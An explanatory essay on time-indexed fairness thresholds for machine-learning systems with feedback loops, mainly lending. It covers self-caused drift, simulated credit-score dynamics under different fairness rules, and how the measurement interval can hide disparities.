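# Time-indexed safety thresholds and metrics for systems with feedback loops

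## Why one measurement misses drift in a system that shapes its own inputs

A safety threshold is a limit on some measure of harm or unfairness that an automated system must not cross. A bank might require, for instance, that its approval rates for two ethnic groups never differ by more than 5 percentage points. A threshold is time-indexed if it depends on when the system is measured. The same bank might allow a 5-point gap in the first year and only a 3-point gap from the second.

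Evaluators need time-indexed thresholds above all for systems with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the inputs it later receives. Being refused a loan can affect an applicant's finances and therefore their next application. Police officers record crimes in the districts they patrol, and the force uses those records to plan its next patrols.

The usual fairness test is a static metric, computed once on a fixed set of data, so it ignores how a system shapes its own inputs. Static metrics can expose serious harm. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, recounts how ProPublica journalists found that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the American justice system, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. But a system can also pass such a test on its first day and do harm that builds up afterwards.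 Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, trace this weakness to the assumption that the system and its environment stay constant. A time-indexed metric drops that assumption and has a value at each time step or over a stretch of steps. A step can be any unit that suits the loop, such as a single decision, a quarter or a round of retraining.

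### Once round the loop

In the lender example, the state (the facts about the population that the lender's decisions change) is the credit record of everyone who might borrow. When someone applies, a model turns their record into a score that reflects the chance of repayment, and the lender approves the loan if the score is above a cut-off. Repaying improves a borrower's record and defaulting damages it, while a refused applicant's record may stay the same. When the same people apply again a year later, the model scores records that the lender's earlier decisions have helped shape.

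Even if the lender's model and cut-off stay the same, the model can treat two groups almost equally in one year and quite unequally three years later, because the people have changed. Retraining the model can also cause drift, because the lender has repayment data only for the people it approved.

In a reinforcing loop, a small initial difference grows with each pass. Gohar and colleagues cite the standard example from predictive policing, where extra patrols in an area lead to more reported incidents there, which lead to more patrols. In a balancing loop, the difference shrinks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works well, the drivers brake and avoid the predicted crash, so the system changes its own data in a way that benefits everyone.

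Engineers call reinforcing loops positive and balancing loops negative, which can confuse readers because some writers on fairness use "negative" to mean harmful. More seriously, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that neither label determines whether the system will settle. A reinforcing loop can level off when it reaches a limit, since no district can receive more than all of the patrols. A balancing loop can overcorrect. If a lender responds to a gap between two groups by shifting approvals against it each quarter by 2.2 times its size, a gap of 2 points becomes −2.4, then 2.9, then −3.5, growing even though every shift opposes it. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether the whole system converges, and whether the state it converges to is desirable.

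### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops in automated decisions and sorted the loops by which part of the process the decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up for later decisions | A speech assistant works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so that new training data come from native speakers |
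| Individual | People's actual characteristics | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics that the model receives | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score rises |
| Model | The data for training the next model | A hiring system gathers performance data only on the people whom the firm hired |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A lender charges a risky applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

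One system can contain several of these loops, and lending can contain all five. An individual loop changes the person, as when a student studies harder to meet a college's published admission rule and becomes better prepared. A feature loop changes the person's record, as when a student only drills for the entrance test and improves the record without becoming better prepared. Pagan and colleagues call both cases adversarial because the people being judged react deliberately, and they concede that many papers don't distinguish the two clearly.

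They then simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where a recommender decides whether to show each user a certain item, and they switched on one loop at a time. In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to each group's current share of the platform. The second group fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 time steps and stayed at that size. In the feature loop, the recommender initially underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error shrank as real clicks came in and was almost gone after 50,000 steps.

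These outcomes follow from the modelling choices and are not predictions about any particular platform, but they show that a feedback loop can create a bias or remove one. An early measurement would have misled an evaluator in both cases, showing near-perfect balance on the platform that was about to lose most of one group and a marked bias on the platform that was about to correct itself.

### Drift from inside and drift from outside

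Drift is change over time in a measured property of a system or its population. Self-caused drift is the part due to the system's own outputs. Krueger and colleagues contrast it with the drift faced by a program that predicts car crashes. If the program was trained on summer data, it will meet unfamiliar conditions when snow falls, but it didn't cause the snow. They call self-caused drift "auto-induced distributional shift". *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls it "performative" drift, as opposed to "intrinsic" drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses "endogenous drift" to mean a change in how one variable in the world affects another, whatever the cause, so that term is not a synonym for self-caused drift.

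Drift that a model does not cause is enough to make a single fairness test unreliable. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on surgical records from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They then tested the models on each quarter of the following ten years of records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The whole data set held about 1.7 million operations. Because the records were historical, the models' predictions could not have influenced anyone's care and so could not have caused the drift. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models, and the gap between Black and white patients widened in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia model's gap between the sexes in calibration, which is the match between predicted and observed risk, narrowed over the same years.

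An evaluator still needs to know what caused the drift, because the remedy depends on it. If the world changed independently of the system, recent data are the natural choice for updating the model, but the update may not help. Davis and colleagues found that adjusting their models to recent cases sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made the gaps worse. If the system caused the change, recent data reflect its earlier decisions, and retraining on them can reinforce the feedback.

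Monitoring the data usually won't show whether a system caused the drift itself. Barboza and colleagues note that changes with quite different causes can look the same in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two popular drift detectors on artificial data with a known self-fulfilling loop, in which a prediction makes similar cases more common. ADWIN, which monitors the data, reliably detected drift when paired with a model that caused it, but it cannot distinguish self-caused drift from other drift. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error rate climbs, detected nothing, because a self-fulfilling loop need not raise the error rate. In these experiments the loop could even lower the error rate, which would make the system appear to be improving.

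To separate the causes, Gower-Winter and colleagues give one label to every case in some region of the data for a trial period, regardless of what the model would have predicted, then swap the labels and repeat. If cases of that kind multiply under one label but not the other, the labels are causing the increase. The method worked well in simulation, even when outside drift was also present, with false alarms in at most 20% of runs. It failed on a data set of credit-card transactions in which only 0.172% were fraudulent. The larger obstacle is ethical, since running the method requires deliberately misclassifying real people or transactions. It also has not been tested in the field, because Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real data set with confirmed self-caused drift and had to add the drift to existing data by hand.

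### Two gaps and the population behind them

Research on fairness often uses two static metrics. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans, and the lender approves 600 and 580 of them respectively, the gap is 2 percentage points in favour of A. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among only those people who would have had the good outcome, which here is repaying the loan. Suppose 700 of the A applicants would repay and the lender approves 560 of them (80%), while 600 of the B applicants would repay and the lender approves 492 of them (82%). On this second metric, the same decisions favour B. The second metric is harder to compute because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

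Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, derive both from what a decision costs the person who receives it. If every refusal costs the same, the difference between the groups' average costs is the demographic parity gap. If a refusal costs something only when the person would have repaid, the result is a close relative of the equal opportunity gap. (It counts the wrongly refused as a share of the whole group, where the standard definition takes them as a share of those who would repay.)

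Either gap describes only the population the evaluator measures, and a feedback loop keeps changing that population. Each policy has its own induced population, which is the population that exists after the policy has been in use, as opposed to the one on which it was tested. For example, a lender with a cut-off of 600 approves an applicant with a credit score of 610, who repays the loan and returns the next year with a score of 630. A lender with a cut-off of 620 refuses the same applicant, who returns with 610 and is refused again. Even if both lenders tested their policies on identical records, after thousands of such decisions they no longer serve the same population.

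For this reason, Valdrighi and colleagues evaluate each policy on the population that results from it, and they find conditions under which the policy that looked worse on old data becomes the better one. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) notes that requiring equal approval rates, either overall or among the qualified, can widen the underlying differences between groups. A metric can also improve because people are worse off. In the model of Valdrighi and colleagues, if a refusal harms people's ability to repay more than a default does, a stricter cut-off can reduce the number of wrongly refused applicants, because some of the people it refuses become too risky to count as wrongly refused.

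### A gap that passes its audit

A breach can go unnoticed between two measurements. For example, a lender starts with a demographic parity gap of 2 percentage points and a threshold of 5. A reinforcing loop makes the gap grow by 15% a quarter, so it is 2 × 1.15ⁿ after *n* quarters. An auditor measures it once a year. The table compares this lender with two others whose gaps shrink by 10% a quarter.

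| End of quarter | Grows 15% from 2.0 | Shrinks 10% from 2.0 | Shrinks 10% from 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (launch) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 4 (first audit) | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 (second audit) | 6.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

At the first audit, the growing gap has reached 3.5 points and the lender passes comfortably. The gap crosses the threshold during the seventh quarter, but the auditor doesn't discover this until the end of the eighth, when the gap is 6.1 points and the lender has been in breach for more than a quarter. If the gap had crossed the threshold just after an audit, the breach would have gone undetected for nearly a year.

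At launch, the first and second lenders both have a gap of 2.0, and nobody could tell from a test that day which gap would triple in two years and which would shrink by more than half. A single measurement a year later has the same problem. At the end of the fourth quarter, an auditor with no earlier records finds a gap of 3.5 at both the first and third lenders. Both pass, although the first is three quarters away from a breach and the third is recovering from one.

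From two readings, 2.0 points at launch and 3.5 a year later, an auditor can calculate that the gap is growing by 15% a quarter and project that it will cross the threshold in the seventh quarter. A rule based only on pass or fail discards this warning. Real readings are noisier than these. With 2,000 applicants in each group and approval rates near one half, each measured gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a rise from 2.0 to 3.5 could be due to chance. Real growth rates also change as a loop runs, and two readings cannot show that change.

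An evaluator also cannot assume that a system will drift at the same rate as a similar one. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrol-planning algorithms for Baltimore and found that they responded differently to the same kind of feedback. Which algorithm drifted most slowly depended on which fairness gap was measured. A long-term version of kernel density estimation, a method that smooths recorded crimes into a map of risk, had the slowest-changing gap in 75% of scenarios when the study compared neighbourhoods, 50% when it compared racial groups by the average police presence each received, and 37.5% when it compared police presence with crime.

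### What the existing measures leave out

In their October 2025 review *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues give some idea of how rarely evaluators have planned for any of this. They searched two large libraries of computing research for papers from January 2017 to August 2023 that proposed a way to measure an ethical principle such as fairness, privacy or transparency. They added papers from citations and from three experts, then screened the results down to 257 papers. From these they extracted 791 measures, 46.4% of which were for fairness.

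Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where a threshold should lie. No paper in the collection discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring. A handful of papers on environmental harm came closest, tracking energy use or carbon emissions through training and deployment.

The "no paper" finding covers only peer-reviewed work that Rismani and colleagues collected up to February 2024. Research on fairness over time did exist by then. For example, Gohar and colleagues describe a criterion from 2021 that compares the total reward two groups can expect over many rounds of decisions. But much of that research aims to design better decision policies, while Rismani and colleagues were looking for papers that offer a measure, and the two literatures seem to have had little contact. An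 evaluator who chooses from the general pool of fairness measures will therefore usually have to decide both what threshold to use and when to measure.

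## Lending: decisions that pass a fairness test and do harm later

A borrower who defaults on a loan ends up with a lower credit score than if the lender had refused them. A lender that approves more people from a disadvantaged group can therefore close a fairness gap while damaging the group's credit records. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows when this happens.

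### The change in a group's mean score

The model covers one time step. A lender faces two groups of applicants and knows each person's credit score, which determines the chance that the person will repay. The lender may set a different cut-off score for each group, and the share of a group that it approves is the selection rate. Repayment and default each change a borrower's score by a fixed number of points, and a refusal leaves it unchanged.

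The quantity of interest is Δμ, the change in a group's mean score over the step:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people whom the lender approves, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for someone who gets the loan. The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative. Liu and colleagues call a decline "active harm".

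In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. A borrower who repays with probability *p* can expect a change of 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), or 225*p* − 150. This is zero when *p* is two thirds, so a loan helps on average only if the chance of repayment is higher than that. If the lender sets its cut-off at a 60% chance of repayment, the marginal borrower (the last one approved) can expect to lose 15 points.

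That loss may not show up in Δμ. For example, an invented group has five equal-sized bands of applicants, whose chances of repayment are 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30%. The lender approves the strongest band first and works down.

| Selection rate | Chance of repayment in the last band approved | Expected change for that band (points) | Δμ for the whole group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
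| 40% | 75% | +18.8 | +14.3 |
| 60% | 60% | −15.0 | +11.3 |
| 80% | 45% | −48.8 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −82.5 | −15.0 |

The change in the group's mean score, Δμ, rises to a peak and then falls as the selection rate increases, because each additional borrower is less likely to repay than the one before. Liu and colleagues call the plot of Δμ against the selection rate the outcome curve. Here it peaks at a selection rate of 40% and drops below zero at about 82%. At 60%, the group's mean score still rises by 11.3 points, even though a third of the borrowers have loans that lower their scores on average.

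### Why equal approval rates can lower scores

How far down the bands a lender goes depends on how much it earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. In one of their two simulations, Liu and colleagues assume that a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. By a formula in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a more recent lending simulation, a lender that charges 25% interest also breaks even at 80% if a default costs the whole sum lent and a repaid loan earns only the interest.

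A lender that only maximises profit therefore stops at an 80% chance of repayment, well above the two-thirds chance below which loans hurt borrowers. Liu and colleagues make this ordering their main assumption, that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. Under that assumption the profit-maximising policy cannot cause decline, because every approved borrower contributes an expected gain to Δμ and every refused applicant contributes zero. The assumption can fail when interest rates are high. By the same formula, a lender that charges 67% interest breaks even at a 60% chance of repayment, so its most profitable policy includes borrowers who can expect to lose up to 15 points.

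Requiring equal approval rates removes the protection, because the lender no longer judges each loan on its own. To approve more people in one group, it must also approve more in the other, so it will make loans it expects to lose money on in one group if profits from the other cover the losses.

Suppose the invented group makes up 18% of applicants. In the larger group, which makes up the other 82%, nine people in ten have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Raising both groups' approval rates by one percentage point adds 18 borrowers from the smaller group for every 82 from the larger. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, 18 loans in the smaller group's weakest band lose an average of 2.5 each, or 45 in total. The 82 loans in the larger group earn an average of 0.75 each, or 61.5 in total. The lender still profits overall, so it keeps raising the approval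 rate until it has approved 90% of both groups.

| Lender's policy | Approved, smaller group | Approved, larger group | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) | Δμ, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | 90% | 70 | 64 | +10.5 |
| Maximum profit with equal opportunity | 80% | 86% | 6 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Maximum profit with equal approval rates | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.5 | −6.8 |

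An auditor with a threshold of 5 points on either gap would pass the third policy on both tests, even though it is the only one that lowers the smaller group's scores. The first policy fails both tests badly but raises those scores the most. None of the three policies brings the groups' scores together, because the larger group's mean rises by more than 50 points under each.

Liu and colleagues found the same kind of harm with real credit scores. They used 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003 and set the population at 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the mean score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity raised it about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered the mean score, because risky loans were so expensive that even a lender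 bound by equal approval rates made fewer of them.

Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity can also cause decline, including in some settings where equal approval rates bring improvement. The rule can even lead the lender to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than a pure profit-maximiser would. This can happen when the group is so unequal internally that the few members the lender already approves account for most of those who would repay.

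A fairness rule that raises a group's approvals is more likely to help when scores understate the group's ability to repay, because a profit-maximising lender would otherwise approve too few of its members. Vamossy (2024) found evidence of such errors by comparing a widely used American credit score with a machine-learning model of default. The score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores, and the model's more accurate predictions improved the standing of young, low-income and minority borrowers.

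Liu and colleagues also suggest replacing both fairness rules with maximising Δμ for the disadvantaged group, subject to a limit on the lender's lost profit. In the invented group, a lender whose limit was high enough would approve 40%. The method needs a good estimate of how loans change scores, because a wrong one would lead the lender to the wrong selection rate.

### A hundred steps instead of one

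Liu and colleagues stopped after one step because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might matter more than the lender's decisions. Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues simulated the loop over more steps, and Srinivasan (2020) describes the results in *ML-fairness-gym*. At each step, an applicant arrives and the lender decides whether to approve a loan. If it is approved, a random draw weighted by the applicant's chance of repayment determines whether they repay. The outcome changes the borrower's score and therefore the group's average in later steps.

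Over 100 steps, a lender that enforced equal opportunity sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising lender would have. The group's scores fell, and the credit gap between the groups ended up wider than under profit maximisation. The lending results in *FairSense* (2025) also favour the profit-maximising lender. But Srinivasan reports that the disadvantaged group received significantly more loans from the equal-opportunity lender. Whether the group was better off depends on whether loans or scores matter more, which a simulation cannot determine. Some later studies, such as *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024), report both loans and scores, along with the share of creditworthy applicants who got a loan over the whole run.

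That last figure can show a gap that is absent from every individual step. Suppose a lender approves 80% of creditworthy applicants from both groups in the first year and 50% from both in the second. The equal opportunity gap is zero each year. Suppose also that group A had 800 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 200 in the second, while group B had 200 and then 800. Over the two years, the lender approved 740 of A's 1,000 creditworthy applicants and 560 of B's. The gap is 18 points because most of B's creditworthy applicants applied in the year with the lower approval rate. Srinivasan identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the total.

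### When approval changes what people do next

Credit scores change with repayment, but people also respond to the lending decision itself. Zhang, Tu and colleagues model this in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020). The lender cannot see whether a person is qualified (able to repay), only a score that is higher on average for qualified people. At each step, it resets its cut-offs to maximise immediate profit, with or without a fairness rule. A person's chance of being qualified at the next step depends on whether they are qualified now, whether the lender approved them and their group.

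Approval can make people more or less likely to be qualified later. The money and opportunity may help them become or remain qualified, but approval may also weaken their motivation because they already have what they wanted.

Whether a looser cut-off raises or lowers the long-run share of qualified people depends on how approval affects later qualification. Suppose an unqualified person has a 40% chance of being qualified next time after an approval and 20% after a refusal, while a qualified person has a 90% chance of staying qualified after an approval and 70% after a refusal. If the lender approves 80% of qualified and 50% of unqualified applicants at every step, the share of qualified people settles at 68%. If it loosens its cut-off and approves 90% and 70%, the share rises to 74%. If the effects of approval and refusal are swapped, so that approval weakens motivation, the same loosening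 lowers the share from 54% to 48%.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for two groups whose scores follow the same pattern but who respond differently to decisions. When the leg-up effect dominates, equal approval rates and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged. Both rules widen the gap or leave it unchanged when the loss of motivation dominates. The proof assumes that there is only one pair of qualification rates at which the system can settle. If the two groups' scores follow different patterns but the groups would have reached equal qualification without either rule, imposing either one creates a gap between them.

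The system may never reach a steady state. Zhang and colleagues used COMPAS data to simulate decisions about whether to jail defendants, and tried 125 settings in which jail reduced later reoffending. The reoffending rate oscillated in 29% of them. This is a balancing loop that overcorrects. High reoffending leads to more jailing, which lowers reoffending, which leads to less jailing. A single audit's result would depend on when in the cycle it took place.

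### When people copy their neighbours

Zhang and colleagues let groups differ in how they respond to decisions. Raab and Liu, in *Unintended Selection* (2021), remove that difference and ask whether a gap can survive without it. (This is Yang Liu, a co-author of Zhang's, whereas Lydia Liu led the one-step study.) Their groups are isolated communities that are alike in every way except size and the share of people who start out qualified. People decide whether to become qualified by copying neighbours who seem to be doing well. If W₁ is the average success of qualified people, W₀ that of unqualified people and W̄ the average over the whole community, the qualified share *s* changes from one step to the next by the replicator equation, which Raab and Liu borrow from evolutionary theory:

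*s*(next) = *s* × W₁ / W̄

The lender uses one cut-off for everyone, so W₁ and W₀, which measure how well qualified and unqualified people do, are the same in every community. The odds of being qualified, *s*/(1 − *s*), therefore change by the same factor everywhere. In a community where 40% of people are qualified, the odds are 0.67, and in one where 60% are, they are 1.5, which is 2.25 times as high. If qualified people do 1.2 times as well as unqualified people for one step, the shares rise to 44% and 64%, but the ratio of the odds is still 2.25. The shares stop changing when qualified and unqualified people do equally well, and the gap between the communities remains.

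Throughout this period, the lender approves qualified people at the same rate in both communities, so its equal opportunity gap is zero at every time step. Its approval rates for unqualified people are also equal across the two communities. Repeating the test would not expose the problem, because the communities differ in how many people are qualified, which the metric does not measure.

Equal approval rates did not close the gap in Raab and Liu's simulations either. They led to what economists call a patronizing equilibrium, where the lender approves many unqualified people from the less-qualified group and the group has little reason to become qualified. This result depends heavily on the payoffs that Raab and Liu chose. They gave an unqualified person with a loan a success value of 5.5 and a qualified person with a loan a value of 1.0, so when loans are easy to get, people who copy their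 successful neighbours stay unqualified.

A feedback rule that adjusts each group's cut-off in proportion to the current difference in qualification did close the gap. In this model, the rule has to be stricter with the less-qualified group, because a higher cut-off makes qualifying worthwhile. It also opens a small equal opportunity gap while it works. Raab and Liu point out that the lender can also lower all the cut-offs, so that nobody loses a loan they would have had under the common cut-off. They consider the strict isolation of the groups their weakest assumption, and suspect that even a little copying between communities would equalise qualification under the common cut-off.

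### A harmful loop that equal approval rates break

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about equal approval rates in *Dynamic fairness* (2019). In their model, the lender has a fixed number of loans and gives them to the people with the highest scores, who are exactly those who will repay. Because the lender never makes a mistake, it satisfies nearly every common definition of fairness except demographic parity. Between steps, each group's mean score falls by a fixed fraction, because people have expenses, and rises by an amount proportional to the group's approval rate.

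The example has 100 people in a protected group, 200 others and 50 loans. At each step, each group's mean score halves and then rises by 5 times that group's approval rate. The protected group starts with a mean of 1.5 and the others with 2.0. The perfectly accurate lender approves 11% of the protected group and 19% of the others, and the gap in means grows from 0.5 to 0.66 after one step and 0.89 after two. The gap keeps growing until the protected group gets no loans at all and the others have a mean of 2.5.

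With equal approval rates, the lender approves one person in six from each group. Both groups then gain the same amount at every step, while the gap between them halves each time, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. Both means settle at about 1.67. At that point the groups are identical, so choosing the best applicants within each group is the same as choosing the best overall, and the rule no longer reduces accuracy. The average over all 300 people is also 1.67 when the protected group receives no loans, so in this model the rule redistributes a fixed total without increasing it.

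### What approval does compared with refusal

The models disagree about equal approval rates mainly because they assume different effects of approving one more person.

| Model | Effect of a positive decision | Effect of a refusal | Result of equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score rises on average only if repayment is likelier than 2 in 3 | None | Can lower the disadvantaged group's mean |
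| Zhang and colleagues | Raises or lowers the chance of being qualified later | The reverse, by comparison | Narrow the gap in the first case, widen it in the second |
| Raab and Liu | Makes staying unqualified more attractive, at the payoffs simulated | Makes qualifying more attractive | Less-qualified group stays behind |
| Paaßen and colleagues | Always raises the group's mean | The mean declines | Close the gap |

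Paaßen and colleagues leave out the harm of default, and Liu and colleagues leave out the harm of refusal. If the one-step model included refusal, and each refused applicant lost 30 points, the borrower with a 60% chance of repayment would lose 15 points with the loan and 30 without it, so the loan would be the better outcome. The break-even chance of repayment would fall from 67% to 53%. In the invented group, maximum profit would go from looking like the best policy for the group to being the worst, with the mean falling by 13.5 points, compared with 9.8 under equal approval rates and 4.5 under equal opportunity.

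Liu and colleagues note that a refused application may lower a credit score slightly, though much less than a default would, and they show how to add a larger effect where a refusal does lasting damage. Valdrighi and colleagues, whose work on dominated policies reuses this model, include a separate term for the harm of refusal but set it to zero for lending. However, a credit score may not reflect all the harm. An applicant who is refused a loan to replace a broken car may lose a job long before any credit record shows the effect.

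### Models and observed borrowers

None of these studies followed borrowers after a lender changed its policy. Liu and colleagues used real scores and default rates, but they assumed the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. They counted a debt as a default if it was at least 90 days overdue within the following 18 to 24 months. Zhang and colleagues took their starting repayment rates and score distributions from the same 2003 data and simulated everything after that, because they had no data on the same people through repeated decisions. They warn that the probabilities in their model are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion. Paaßen and colleagues describe their model as "not necessarily realistic" and offer it as proof that such loops can exist.

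*Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Black Americans are substantially more likely than white Americans both to have a mortgage application rejected and to default. It applies six common definitions of fairness to the market and reaches very different conclusions depending on the definition. Data on observed borrowers describe the state of the market but cannot show how the same people would have fared after the opposite decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses one part of this problem, missing repayment records, but tests its method in a simulated lending environment.

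Recent simulations still differ in their basic assumptions. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* includes applicants who stop applying when they feel unfairly treated, which the one-step model leaves out. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a loan raises the borrower's score whenever the chance of repayment is above 50%. A borrower with a 60% chance gains from approval in that study but loses 15 points in the model of Liu and colleagues. Neither result is an estimate from real loans.

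## Choosing what to measure over time

To follow a lender's fairness for two years, an evaluator has to choose what to measure, how often to measure it, and how to summarise the results. Any of these choices can change which of two lenders looks fairer, so it is safest to make them before seeing the data.

### The goal comes before the formula

Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, recommend starting from the ethical goal rather than from the list of known fairness metrics, as evaluators often do. The evaluator states the goal in words specific to the setting, looks for a formula that captures it, and then models how decisions will affect that quantity later. Critics can then say which step they reject, which separates moral disagreements about the goal from disputes about later effects that data can settle.

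The main example is gender quotas for company boards. Several European countries require listed companies to give women a minimum share of board seats, typically 30 to 40%. A 2013 report for the European Commission gave three goals for such measures: helping women compete for posts, limiting the career damage from unequal family duties, and balancing the numbers of men and women in powerful bodies. The last goal looks like demographic parity, which an evaluator could track by counting seats every year.

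But a company might keep its board balanced only by applying the quota at every appointment, while the pool of qualified candidates never changes. Schwöbel and Remmers don't count this as success, because they think a good intervention eventually makes itself redundant. When they try to write the goal as a formula, they return to the first goal, helping women compete. An evaluator who agrees would count the women among qualified candidates as well as the women on boards.

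Lending raises the same issue. Liu and colleagues were concerned with the well-being of the disadvantaged group, so they measured the change in its mean credit score. An evaluator concerned with people's prospects would have to track qualification itself, which the equal opportunity gap does not capture in Raab and Liu's model. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes "qualification gain parity", which requires the average expected gain in qualification to be the same for every group. However, equal gains preserve any existing gap. If two groups start with mean scores of 620 and 700 and both gain 20 points, they satisfy the metric but remain 80 points apart.

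### A gap between groups or the welfare of the worse-off group

Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and considers two changes.

| Policy | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Gap (points) | Rate for the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 40% | 20 | 40% |
| Change 1 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| Change 2 | 75% | 50% | 25 | 50% |

Change 1 closes the gap without helping anyone in group B, while Change 2 widens the gap but gives group B a quarter more loans. Valdrighi and colleagues call measures of the gap egalitarian and measures of the worse-off group's outcome Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging institutions by how the worst-off fare. They prove that in their lending model, giving more weight to Rawlsian fairness never lowers either group's approval rate, whereas giving more weight to egalitarian fairness may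 lower the advantaged group's rate.

The Rawlsian measure gives the same score to approval rates of 51% and 50% as to 95% and 50%, so an evaluator whose goal is equal standing between groups also needs to measure the gap. Recording which group is ahead is also useful, because a policy can help the disadvantaged group so much that it overtakes the other and the gap then grows in the opposite direction.

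The lender's accuracy is a poor substitute for either measure. In Valdrighi and colleagues' model, a borrower who defaults gets a lower score, which makes the next decision about that borrower easier to get right. The lender's error costs can therefore fall partly because its loans have harmed people.

### How long a step should be

A measurement interval that is too long can hide the loop completely. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. The first plan gives country A 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B 20,000 in each of the last two. The second gives each country 10,000 every month. Under either plan, each country has received 40,000 doses by the end of the fourth month. A monthly count shows that under the first plan A was ahead by 20,000 doses after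 one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three. If early doses save more lives than later ones, the final count misses the harm to country B.

Alamdari and colleagues name four schedules for checking fairness. Long-term fairness is checked only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, and anytime fairness at every step. Bounded fairness is checked whenever some condition is met, such as the delivery of another million doses.

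Measuring at regular intervals can be misleading when the loop oscillates, as it did in some of Zhang and colleagues' simulations. If a gap swings between 2 points every January and 8 points every July, an auditor who measures it each January will always find 2. To detect the cycle, the auditor needs more than two readings per cycle.

A very short step causes different problems. If applicants return to a lender after about a year, the first eleven monthly readings cover people the new policy has not yet affected. A flat series over those months is weak evidence about the loop. Each short step also contains few decisions. If a lender with 2,000 applicants per group each quarter switches to weekly readings, each reading covers only about 154 per group. At approval rates near one half, the standard error of the gap rises from about 1.6 points to 5.7, which is larger than a 5-point threshold.

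The step should therefore be short enough to give several readings per cycle of the loop, and long enough to keep the error well below the threshold. If no step length does both, the evaluator has to accept either noisy readings or late detection. Defining a step as a fixed number of decisions, as bounded fairness allows, keeps the error roughly constant, but each step then takes longer when decisions are less frequent.

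### When steps contain different numbers of people

Averaging the gap over steps gives every step the same weight, however many people it contains. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this hides a large disparity. In the first step, one blue applicant and 100 red applicants ask for loans, and the bank refuses them all. In the second step, 100 blue applicants and one red applicant ask, and the bank approves them all. The demographic parity gap is zero in both steps, so the average gap is zero. Overall, the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red applicants, a gap of 98 percentage points. This is an extreme case of the Simpson's paradox that Srinivasan found in simulated lending.

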